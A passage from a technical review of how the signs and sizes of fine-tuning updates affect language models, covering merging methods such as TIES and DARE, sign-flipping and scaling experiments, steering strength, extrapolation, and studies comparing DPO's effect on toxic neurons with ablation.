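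Networks did better when the pruned weights stayed at zero than when they stayed at their starting values, probably because the pruning rule tends to pick weights that training was already moving toward zero. Zhou and colleagues then skipped the second round of training and kept only the weights of the untrained network that training would have made large without changing their sign. This network recognized 80% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Giving the kept weights one constant size, with their original signs, raised the best result to 86%.

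These results concern the signs of whole weights in small image classifiers. Most of the tests also trained the network further, which could correct the sizes of the weights. An entry of an update is a change to a weight that already works, so claims about its sign need separate evidence.

### Electing a sign for each entry

Some of that evidence comes from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one. If one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it, adding them cancels part of both changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, proposed a method with three steps:

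1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries (usually the top 20%) and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the sum.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign.

The editor then multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it to the pretrained weights. The table shows the steps for three task vectors with three entries each, keeping the two largest entries of each.

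| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Task B | −2 | −6 | 1 |
| Task C | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Sum after trimming | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| Elected sign | + | − | − |
| TIES result | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| Plain average | 2 | −3 | −0.7 |

Plain averaging shrinks the third entry to −0.7, because the two small positive values offset half of task C's −4 and averaging then divides the remaining −2 by three. TIES trims the two small values first, so it keeps the full −4.

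In one of two tests of how much the signs matter, Yadav and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of entries in (IA)³ task vectors. Average performance on eleven language tasks fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, while flipping the smaller ones had little effect. They concluded that large entries need the right signs. But flipping an entry with probability q multiplies its average contribution by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.5, the large entries contribute nothing on average, and at q = 1 they push the model the opposite way. The test changed the update's total effect along with its individual signs, so the results don't show which change lowered performance.

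In the other test, they replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. Better signs evidently improve merging a lot, though an editor would normally have to do the joint training to get them.

The election itself contributed less. Leaving it out lowered performance by 1.4 points when merging T5-Base models and 1.1 points with (IA)³. Using a coefficient of 1 instead of a tuned one lowered it by 2.5 and 5.2 points, respectively. In *MAGMAX*, Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024) found even less benefit when they split image datasets into a series of tasks and merged a model for each. TIES averaged 71.8% accuracy, the same as plain averaging and as picking each weight at random from one of the models.

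### Dropping entries and discarding their sizes

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models are Super Mario* that a model can work without most of the entries of an update, whatever their signs. Their method, DARE, sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, each ten times its original size. Each output of a matrix is a sum over many entries, and the rescaling keeps its average over the random choices equal to the original output, since (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 1.

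Models fine-tuned for math, code or following instructions lost little performance when DARE dropped 90% of the entries in their updates. The 70-billion-parameter version of WizardMath, a math model, tolerated the loss of 99%, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not. Rescaling the remaining entries was essential. With rescaling, dropping 90% of the entries in the 7-billion-parameter version's update left the activations in every layer very similar to the original ones (cosine similarity above 0.95). Without it, the similarity fell to about 0.68.

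Yu and colleagues took their results to show that updates are extremely redundant. The weights themselves are not, since dropping 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights, instead of 10% of its update, cut accuracy on GSM8K from 64.2% to 0.4%. Dropping entries also did damage when the update was large. The code model WizardCoder comes from Code Llama, which in turn comes from Llama 2. WizardCoder's update has entries mostly below 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, and DARE works. Many entries exceed 0.01 when the update is measured from Llama 2, and dropping 10% of the update's entries cut the model's score on a code-writing test from 63.4% to zero.

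Rescaling by 1/(1 − p) also requires that the entries be chosen at random. One group of 7-billion-parameter models scored 46.7% on GSM8K after the smallest 70% of entries were dropped, but only 0.4% when the remaining entries were then rescaled. The large entries account for a disproportionate part of the update's effect, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the effect too large. Without rescaling, choosing entries by size can work better than choosing at random. In *Less is More*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2024) merged eight image classifiers after dropping 70% of each update. Average accuracy was 72.2% when they dropped the smallest entries and 66.6% with DARE.

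BitDelta, a compression method from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, does the reverse of DARE by keeping every sign and discarding the sizes. It replaces the update to each matrix with

ΔW' = a·sign(ΔW)

where a is the average absolute value of the entries. Of all possible constants, this one gives the smallest squared error. A short tuning step then adjusts a for each matrix so that the model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions, and the rank-128 version keeps the 128 largest singular values of each update.

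| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 13.6% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned for chat | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| Signs and average size | 18.3% | 41.1% |
| Signs and tuned size | 20.2% | 45.0% |
| Rank-128 update, before tuning | 17.8% | 43.9% |
| Rank-128 update, after tuning | 11.8% | 43.3% |

BitDelta, which keeps the signs of an update's entries, preserved more of what fine-tuning had added than keeping 128 directions per matrix did. Other researchers cited it as evidence that signs are the essential part of an update. But keeping the signs also keeps most of the update's direction in the space of all weights. If the entries are normally distributed around zero, the cosine between ΔW and sign(ΔW) is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The result could therefore mean that the individual signs matter, or only that the update must point in roughly the same direction.

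### Changing the sizes but keeping the signs

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the sizes and signs of an update's entries separately in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*. They used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B), the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, and ViT-B-32, a small version of CLIP. They tested the chat models on eight tests of math, code, general knowledge and following instructions, the reasoning model on four harder tests of math, science and code, and ViT-B-32 on classifying images from eight datasets.

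One experiment raised the size of every entry to a power and then rescaled the sizes to restore their average. With a power of 0.5, for example, sizes of 1, 4 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3, then 2.3, 4.7 and 7 after rescaling. This keeps their order but shrinks the differences between them. Another experiment shuffled the sizes among the entries and left the signs in place, so a large change could end up on a weight that the original update barely changed. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B. ARC is a set of school science questions.

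| Edit to the update | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Sizes to the power 0.5 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Sizes to the power 1.5 | 75.4% | 64.9% | 62.0% |
| Half of the sizes shuffled | 73.0% | 66.1% | 62.8% |
| All sizes shuffled | 70.1% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

The power transforms changed each of the seven reported scores by less than a point. Complete shuffling lowered the GSM8K score by over 5 points but the other scores only a little. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more than knowledge does on which weights change most. There was also less improvement to lose on some tests, since post-training had added about 25 points on GSM8K but only about 5 on ARC.

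Tang and colleagues also drew new sizes from a normal or a uniform distribution, or made them all equal. With the same average size, the three versions performed almost identically. Performance dropped noticeably when they moved the average away from its original value, so they concluded that the average size matters more than the individual sizes.

Tang and colleagues also used that conclusion to improve BitDelta. They sorted the entries by size into 16 groups and gave each group its own average, which brought performance close to that of the original model.

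### Flipping signs and rescaling the rest

To test the signs, Tang and colleagues generalized DARE. They multiply each entry by k with probability p, and by another number γ otherwise. The average multiplier is then pk + (1 − p)γ, and setting it to 1 gives

γ = (1 − kp)/(1 − p)

With k = 0, this is DARE. A negative k flips the signs of the chosen entries. If an editor flips 60% of the entries at full size (p = 0.6, k = −1), the other 40% must be multiplied by 1.6/0.4 = 4 to keep the total the same, since −0.6 + 0.4·4 = 1. In the example with 1,000 entries that each add 0.001, the 600 flipped entries subtract 0.6 and the other 400 add 1.6, so the total is still 1.

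After this rescaling, almost every model tolerated a small share of flipped signs on every task. Llama-3-8B still performed reasonably on GSM8K with up to 60% of the update's signs flipped. On several image tasks, ViT-B-32 lost almost no performance when 90% of the entries were flipped and kept at full size, even though the remaining 10% had to be multiplied by 19.

Larger language models were also robust to sign flips. Tang and colleagues flipped the signs of 70% of the update's entries in Llama-3-70B and halved their size (k = −0.5), and GSM8K accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. Flipping 90% lowered it to 86.7%. In Mixtral-8x7B, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.8% with 70% flipped and to 59.3% with 90% flipped.

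These findings show that not every entry's sign has to be right, but they don't show that the sign of the whole update is unimportant. The edited update is ΔW + e, where e is the change made by the edit. The average of e is zero, so in a large model e is nearly perpendicular to ΔW in the space of all weights. The edited update therefore still contains the original one with a coefficient of about 1, plus random noise. Negating the whole update changes that coefficient to −1, and no rescaling can compensate, because at p = 1 there are no unnegated entries left to enlarge.

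This also explains why flipping was so harmful in the tests by Yadav and colleagues, who didn't rescale the remaining entries. Without rescaling, flipping 60% of all entries would leave an average coefficient of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is a weak negation of the whole update.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that the average size of the entries is what matters. Flipping 60% of the entries and multiplying the rest by 4 makes the average size 0.6 + 0.4·4 = 2.2 times as large. The experiments that changed the average size kept the signs fixed, so the coefficient on the whole update changed by the same factor. The flipping experiments separate the average size from this coefficient, and performance held up better than the change in average size would suggest. The edits need to preserve the average signed effect.

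### Where the tolerance ends

The noise e isn't harmless when it becomes large. To estimate its cost, Tang and colleagues expand the change in the loss to second order,

ΔL ≈ gᵀe + ½·eᵀCe

where g is the gradient of the loss and C is a matrix of its curvature. The rescaling makes the first term zero on average, but in any single draw it can be positive or negative. The second term can't be negative, so it adds to the loss. Both the variance of the first term and the average of the second are proportional to

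I = (1 − k)²·p/(1 − p)

which they call the editing intensity. It is also the average energy of the noise divided by the energy of the original update. The edited update therefore has 1 + I times the original energy.

| Edit | Multiplier for the other entries | Average coefficient without rescaling | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop 90% | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Flip 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
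| Flip one-third | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Flip 60% | 4 | −0.2 | 6 |
| Flip 90% | 19 | −0.8 | 36 |

Flipping entries at full size is four times as intense as dropping the same share of them, which explains why models tolerate less flipping. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B showed almost no loss up to an intensity of 2, so an editor can drop two-thirds of the entries but flip only one-third. Flipping 60% is well past this point, so the damage began before the 60% mark, where performance was still reasonable.

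Beyond that level, accuracy fell first on hard problems. Tang and colleagues divided the GSM8K problems into three groups by difficulty and measured Llama-3-8B's accuracy on each.

| Edit | Intensity | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8% | 78.4% | 58.6% |
| Drop 50% | 1 | 90.2% | 78.6% | 58.2% |
| Drop 90% | 9 | 85.4% | 66.1% | 46.6% |
| Flip 90% at half size | 20 | 33.3% | 13.2% | 4.3% |

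The mix of mistakes also changed. In samples of 100 wrong answers, the model had misunderstood the problem in 24% after the mildest edit and 52% after the strongest. The share that ended in endless repetition rose from 6% to 17%.

The expected damage to a model depends on the edit's intensity, the sizes of the update's entries, and how sharply the loss curves along each entry, so intensity alone doesn't predict it. Llama-3-70B lost less than 5 points from the edit in the last row, and ViT-B-32 lost almost nothing on several tasks at an intensity of 36. Tang and colleagues describe their analysis as a qualitative guide, particularly for strong edits, where it leaves out higher-order terms and interactions between weights.

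The formula also assumes that the choice of entries is random. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested non-random choices in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, an earlier version of the study. They first multiplied all negative entries by k and all positive ones by the usual γ, and GSM8K accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%. They then grouped the entries by the sign of the entry times its gradient, which shows whether making that entry larger would raise or lower the loss. Accuracy fell to 26.8% with k = 0.9 and to 0.15% with k = 1.1, and it was zero for most other values of k.

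None of these edits flipped the sign of any entry. If about half of the products were negative, k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 changed each entry by only about 10%, for an intensity of 0.01. The edits were destructive because billions of small changes all pushed the loss in the same direction instead of canceling. To first order, k = 1.1 should have lowered the loss, since it enlarged the helpful entries and shrank the harmful ones. But it did more damage than k = 0.9, which suggests that so many coordinated changes moved the weights outside the region where the first-order estimate holds.

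### Merging updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as math and coding problems. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared published models and found that this training left 47% to 86% of the weights practically unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 2% to 60% practically unchanged. The updates of two models trained with verifiable rewards were also almost perpendicular to each other in nearly every layer.

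Wu and colleagues found that merging was difficult even though the updates were sparse and nearly perpendicular. Both properties ought to make merging easy, because sparse updates have fewer entries that can conflict, and Ilharco and colleagues had attributed limited interference to task vectors being nearly perpendicular. The table compares two pairs of 7-billion-parameter math models, one pair trained with reinforcement learning (RL) and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). MATH is a set of competition problems.

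| Model | RL pair: GSM8K | RL pair: MATH | SFT pair: GSM8K | SFT pair: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Average score of the two models | 89.1% | 76.3% | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| Merged by averaging weights | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Merged with TIES | 74.9% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Merged with DARE | 83.2% | 63.4% | 95.5% | 72.3% |

All three methods left the merged RL model worse than the model that both had started from. Merging the SFT pair improved its score on GSM8K. It also appeared to improve the MATH score, but one of the two models had become much worse at MATH, and merging only brought the score back to about that of the starting model.

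Wu and colleagues merged a math model and a code model, both trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging them lowered the score on a code-writing test to 15.2%, although the math model alone scored 32.9% and the code model 36.6%. Conflicting signs were probably not the main obstacle to merging. Only 1.9% of all weights had changes with opposite signs, and TIES, which elects one sign for each weight, did worse than plain averaging.

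These results fit the view that a model depends on the combined effect of its update's entries. Averaging two models halves each model's update and adds half of the other's. Unlike the noise from random flips, the added half comes from training, so its effects on the model's output may not cancel out. Even perpendicular updates can interfere if they affect the same outputs.

The signs of particular entries can still matter. Wu and colleagues' method, SAR-Merging, adds the two updates except where their signs conflict. In those places, it keeps the entry from the model whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It then drops some of the small entries and rescales. On the RL pair in the table, it reached 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Without the sensitivity rule, the scores fell to 82.9% and 63.5%, although the rule applied to only 5.6% of the weights. Choosing by sensitivity worked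 where choosing the sign with the larger total had failed, so an entry's effect on the output is a better guide than its size to which sign to keep.

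## How the size of an update changes its effect

An editor can keep every direction in an update and change only λ, the coefficient that scales the whole update. The experiments that changed the average size of an update's entries while keeping their signs did roughly this. The effect is proportional to λ for small edits, but fine-tuning updates and steering vectors are often too large for this to hold. The second-order term of the expansion explains much of the deviation.

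### The second-order expansion

Let L be the model's average loss on some set of texts, θ its weights and τ the update. Then

L(θ + λτ) ≈ L(θ) + λ·gᵀτ + ½·λ²·τᵀHτ

where g is the gradient of the loss at θ and H is its curvature matrix, as in the estimate for randomly flipped entries. The linear term is the slope of the loss along τ, multiplied by the distance traveled, and it changes sign with λ. The quadratic term measures how much the slope changes along the way. Since λ² is the same for λ and −λ, this term keeps its sign, which is positive wherever the loss curves upward.

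For the loss that fine-tuning minimized, gᵀτ is normally negative because training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) points out that in the simplest case τ = −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so gᵀτ = −η·‖g‖². If gᵀτ = −2 and τᵀHτ = 2, the loss changes by −2λ + λ².

| λ | Linear term | Quadratic term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
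| −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 9 | 3 |

Multiplying the update by 0.1 or −0.1 changes the loss by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. Multiplying it by 1 lowers the loss by 1, while multiplying it by −1 raises the loss by 3. Tripling the update also raises the loss by 3, as much as reversing it does, and multiplying it by −3 raises the loss by 15.

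The fine-tuning loss is lowest at λ = 1 because training converges where the gradient is zero. *DisTaC* (2025) uses this fact to get g + Hτ ≈ 0. Multiplying by τᵀ gives gᵀτ ≈ −τᵀHτ, as in the example. For other losses, the best coefficient is −gᵀτ/(τᵀHτ) if the curvature is positive, and it can be far from 1.

If the pretrained model is close to its lowest loss on ordinary text, g is close to zero there and only the quadratic term remains. Adding and subtracting τ then raise the loss equally, as with a task vector's side effects on other tasks.

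### When part of an update works better than all of it

Fine-tuning on one task finds the point with the lowest loss on that task, but the average loss over many tasks may reach its minimum before that point. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) apply the expansion to this average in *Task Vector Descent*. If longer training lengthens τ without changing its direction, the linear term grows in proportion to τ's length and the quadratic term in proportion to the square of that length. The best λ therefore halves when τ doubles in length.

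One experiment tested the effect of update size by training a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text in turn. After each run of batches from one kind, a fraction λ of the update was kept, and the optimizer's stored averages were scaled to match. With runs of 512 batches, the model improved by 0.463 bits per token at λ = 0.6, compared with 0.386 at λ = 1. With runs of a single batch, keeping the whole update (λ = 1) worked best.

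Training with a smaller learning rate doesn't have the same effect. When Baumann and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.6 and kept the whole update, the model improved by only 0.412 bits. To second order, the two changes to the weights are

−λη·G + λη²·C when the editor scales the finished update, and

−λη·G + λ²η²·C when training uses the learning rate λη.

G is the sum of the gradients at the starting point, and C corrects for how each step changes the gradients of later steps. Scaling the finished update keeps its direction, but lowering the learning rate changes the direction slightly because it shrinks C more than G.

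### Preference and utility

Someone editing a model needs to know whether it now favors the intended behavior and whether it can still write a sensible answer. A single loss doesn't separate the two. Xu and colleagues measured both for fine-tuning, LoRA and steering. They write all three as changes to a layer's weights or bias, so one multiplier m can set the strength of each. Setting m = 0 restores the unedited model.

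For each question they took two matched answers, one that shows the concept (A_p) and one that shows its opposite (A_n). They define

preference = log[P(A_p) / P(A_n)]

utility = log[P(u) / (1 − P(u))], where P(u) = P(A_p) + P(A_n)

and the probabilities are those the model gives to each answer. Suppose an edit changes P(A_p) from 0.06 to 0.009 and P(A_n) from 0.02 to 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, although the model has become less likely to give the wanted answer. Utility falls from −2.4 to −4.6. The definition has a weakness, since it counts every other answer as a failure, including good ones.

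The tests used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each edited at one middle layer. The concepts were psychopathy, power-seeking and ten topics from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Fine-tuning and LoRA changed the last matrix of the MLP, and steering changed the residual stream.

All three kinds of edit produced curves of similar shape. Preference changed almost in proportion to m near zero, then its curve bent and finally leveled off. Utility generally peaked near m = 0, fell as m moved away in either direction, and also leveled off. In some cases a small edit raised utility slightly, so the unedited model didn't always have the highest utility.

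Xu and colleagues explain the fall with the idea that a model's activations on ordinary inputs stay near a limited region, which the later layers have learned to process. A strong push moves the activations out of this region, and the later layers become unreliable. They describe the loss of reliability with a factor D(m) between 0 and 1:

preference = (α·m + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β'·D(m) + b'

Here α measures how well the push lines up with the direction for the concept, and the other letters are constants. Utility has no α·m term under the assumption that the push is nearly perpendicular to the direction for utility. A push of either sign therefore harms utility only by leaving the region.

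These formulas fitted most of the measured curves with an R² above 0.95. This is modest support, because D(m) has separate constants for positive and negative m, and the preference formula has nine adjustable constants in all. Predicting the curves for new questions was a harder test. For steering vectors, the R² for preference was at least 0.65 in 17 of 18 cases. For fine-tuned weights on the AxBench topics, it was negative in all four cases, meaning the predicted curve did worse than a flat line, and it was as low as −12.03. One likely reason is that the push from a weight edit, unlike the push from steering, depends on the input. The AxBench test sets also had only eight questions per topic.

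*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the two ends of the curve without assuming such a region. It proves that in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, weak steering raises the loss in proportion to the square of the coefficient. This is the case of the expansion where g is zero. When steering is very strong, the steering vector dominates the residual stream. A transformer normalizes the stream before computing the output, so the output stops depending on the prompt and the loss can't get much worse.

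Both the U-shape near zero and the plateau appeared in eleven language models. As the coefficient increased, the frequency of the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but most individual words related to the concept became more likely and then less likely as a few words took up most of the probability. With a very large coefficient on a vector for joy, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.

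### Coefficients above 1

If fine-tuning ends at the lowest point along τ, going further can only raise the loss. Going further can help if training stopped early, or if the developer cares about something other than the training loss. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this on chat models trained on human preferences. Their method, ExPO, takes the weights θ₀ before preference training and θ₁ after it, and computes

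θ₂ = θ₁ + α·(θ₁ − θ₀)

which is the same as adding the update to θ₀ with a coefficient of 1 + α. They expected an improvement because preference training usually penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, and so may stop short.

The experiments tested α from 0.1 to 0.5 on twelve published models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, and used the value that scored best on a development set. The scores came from a separate reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. With a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points. One model with 20 billion parameters gained 2.4 points with the correction and 10.1 without it, so extrapolation probably also amplified a tendency to write long answers.

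In another experiment, they gave one model different amounts of preference data. Its corrected win rate before any preference training was 8.7%.

| Preference data used | Win rate at coefficient 1 | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, a model trained on a fifth of the data beat the fully trained one. The model trained on 40% of the data gained least, so the gain doesn't simply shrink as training continues. Even a small α made that model's answers much longer, so its update may have pointed partly toward length instead of quality.

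Extrapolation also failed when the update came from other pairs of models. Going from a pretrained model past its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse, and so did going from one instruction-tuned model past another built on a different base model. In both cases, quality might have stopped rising along the line by the time it reached the second model.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems better suited to extrapolation. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most weights changed in nearly a straight line during such training, so they could estimate a later model from two early ones. When they extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, peaked near the projected step 900, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 3. Accuracy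 fell beyond that point because any error in the estimated direction grows in proportion to the coefficient.

Alternating between training and extrapolation is meant to keep such errors small. With 100 extrapolated steps after every 20 training steps, the model passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 training steps, compared with 1,100 steps of ordinary training. A coefficient of 3 is large for the update at step 300 but would be excessive for the update from a finished run, so interpreting a coefficient requires knowing how long the training ran.

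Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, interpolated between the parameters of two coding models and extrapolated past both. The first model was rewarded for programs that passed small tests, which slow programs can do, and the second only for programs that passed every test. With a coefficient of 0 giving the first model and 1 the second, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from −0.5 to 1.5. As the coefficient increased over that range, including beyond the two trained models, fewer programs failed for running too long or using too much memory, and more failed for giving wrong answers.

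At a coefficient of 2, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strictly trained model's, on problems that both models solved. At more extreme coefficients, the models often ran out of tokens before producing a usable program. The safe range of coefficients was narrower for a model with 7 billion parameters than for one with 32 billion. Although the average stayed flat, for 47.2% of the hard problems the models found a solution at some coefficients but not at others.

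### Correcting sizes after merging

Merging models changes the size of their updates, even unintentionally. For example, if two perpendicular updates have length 1 and each affects only its own task, their average has length 0.71 and contains each update with a coefficient of 0.5. Multiplying the average by 1.41 restores the length to 1 but raises each coefficient only to 0.71. Restoring the full effect on both tasks requires multiplying the average by 2, which raises each coefficient to 1.

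Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, correct the sizes layer by layer after merging, in one of two ways. The first uses only the weights and compares the length of the merged update with the lengths of the originals. In the example it gives the factor 1.41. The second runs at least one unlabeled input per task through the models and measures how much each update changes a layer's output. Its factor is

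ξ = average over tasks of (change in the specialized model / change in the merged model)

where each change is a length. In the example ξ is 2. For a linear layer with a given input, multiplying the change in output by ξ has the same effect as multiplying ΔW by ξ.

Enlarging the merged update harms accuracy more in some layers than in others. To find the most sensitive layers, the researchers enlarged the update by 10% in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on a general image dataset. They then allowed the update only to shrink in the ten most sensitive layers and only to grow in the rest.

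The table shows average accuracy on eight image tasks for three merging methods based on singular value decomposition. Separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5%.

| Merging method | No correction | From weights | From outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV-M | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Iso-C | 83.1% | 82.3% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Iso-CTS | 81.3% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% |

The weight correction harmed Iso-C because it shrank the update, which needed to grow, judging by the outputs. Simpler merging methods gained more from using both corrections. The score for adding task vectors rose from 69.1% to 78.9%, and the score for TIES rose from 72.4% to 78.1%. When a Llama-2 chat model was merged with a Llama-2 math model, the weight correction alone raised the GSM8K score from 43.8% to 51.1%. For models fine-tuned with (IA)³, the gains were at most 0.7 points.

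These corrections scale each layer's update without changing its direction, but they change the direction of the model's overall update because the scaling factors differ between layers. The image tests kept λ at 0.3 for the two simpler methods, so some of the corrections' gain may come from a better overall update size, which an editor could also get by tuning λ.

### Choosing a coefficient and comparing methods

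The expansion gives a formula for the best λ, but people editing a model rarely have the gradient and curvature it requires. They usually test several values on examples held out from fine-tuning and keep the best. This takes little compute because changing λ requires no training. When Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors, values from 0.3 to 0.5 often came close to the best result, but the best value varied so much between experiments that they recommend tuning it each time.

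The number of possible coefficient combinations grows quickly with the number of updates. *MAP* (2024) approximates each task's score as a quadratic function of the coefficients, fitted to a sample of merged models. For two tasks, the function has six unknown constants, and about 20 measured pairs of coefficients are enough to estimate them without computing g or H. The fitted curve is reliable only near the measured values, because a quadratic can't level off as the real curves do.

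When an edit changes a behavior but lowers general quality, the editor also needs to limit the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output degenerate, then choosing the value below it that best produces the concept while keeping the rise in loss under a set threshold.

Comparing two methods at the same coefficient can be misleading because their updates may differ in size. Suppose that at coefficient λ, method A changes a behavior by 10λ points and causes damage of λ², while method B changes it by 20λ points and causes damage of 4λ². At λ = 1, B looks twice as strong and four times as harmful. But B at λ = 0.5 has the same effect and damage as A at λ = 1, so B could be the same update stored at double size. Scaling the updates to equal energy removes this difference in size, but they can still differ in how much they change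 the behavior. It is fairer to run each method over a range of strengths and compare their effects at the same level of damage.

Training settings can also change which method works better. When Baumann and colleagues trained a small model on 200 books, one after another, keeping only part of each update made the results worse at the lowest learning rate and better at the three higher ones. Partial updates did 12.1% better when each method used the best setting they had found for it.

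## What preference training does that ablation does not

In preference training, the data determine the directions, signs and sizes of the changes to the model's parameters. Comparing the trained model with an ablated one shows how much of the update's effect ablation can reproduce. Researchers have made this comparison mostly for toxicity (insults, obscenities and similar abuse), which negating a task vector can also reduce. They usually train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and compares both against a frozen copy of the original model to discourage large changes.

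### Toxic neurons remain after training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. The probe is a linear classifier that uses the model's last-layer activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. It was right 94% of the time, and its weights give a toxic direction in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues then picked out the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors (their columns of the MLP's last matrix) were most similar to this direction. Many of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely.

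They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, one continuation was ordinary, and they had used the probe to steer the other toward toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the average toxicity score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

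DPO left the weights of the toxic neurons almost unchanged but shifted the residual stream so that these neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to small changes in many neurons in earlier layers.

Most of those earlier neurons were inactive on the test prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation, so any change training makes to its output vector reaches the residual stream with the sign reversed. Training had moved these neurons' output vectors against the offset, so the change added to the offset. For example, a change of −0.02 along the offset, multiplied by an activation of −0.1, adds 0.002 to it.

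The offset resembles steering with a constant vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses such steering to approximate DPO, but notes that the exact result behind it covers only a choice between two next tokens, and that the direction can change with the tokens. In GPT-2, steering achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Lee and colleagues subtracted the toxic direction from the last layer, with a coefficient that gave about the same perplexity as DPO, and toxicity fell to 0.245.

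DPO had left the toxic neurons in place, so Lee and colleagues could reactivate them. Multiplying the input weights of seven of these neurons by 10 brought toxicity back to 0.458.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of toxic neurons, zeroing those neurons in the original model should have a similar effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same model and prompts in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*.

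| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Zero the 100 most toxic neurons | 0.403 | 22.0 |
| Zero the 1,000 most toxic neurons | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Zero the 1,000 most toxic neurons with positive activations | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| Lower toxic neurons to their activations after DPO | 0.335 | 21.7 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Zeroing 1,000 neurons worked less well than zeroing 100 because many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations. These neurons push the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and zeroing them removes that effect. When the researchers left them unchanged, zeroing achieved 54% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but with much higher perplexity.

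Yang and colleagues also argue that reactivating toxic neurons doesn't prove that DPO works by suppressing them. A large enough boost to a toxic neuron could make any model toxic, much as adding a steering vector would.

To find what else DPO had changed, they calculated how much each neuron reduced writing along the toxic direction u:

r = (m·v − m'·v')ᵀu

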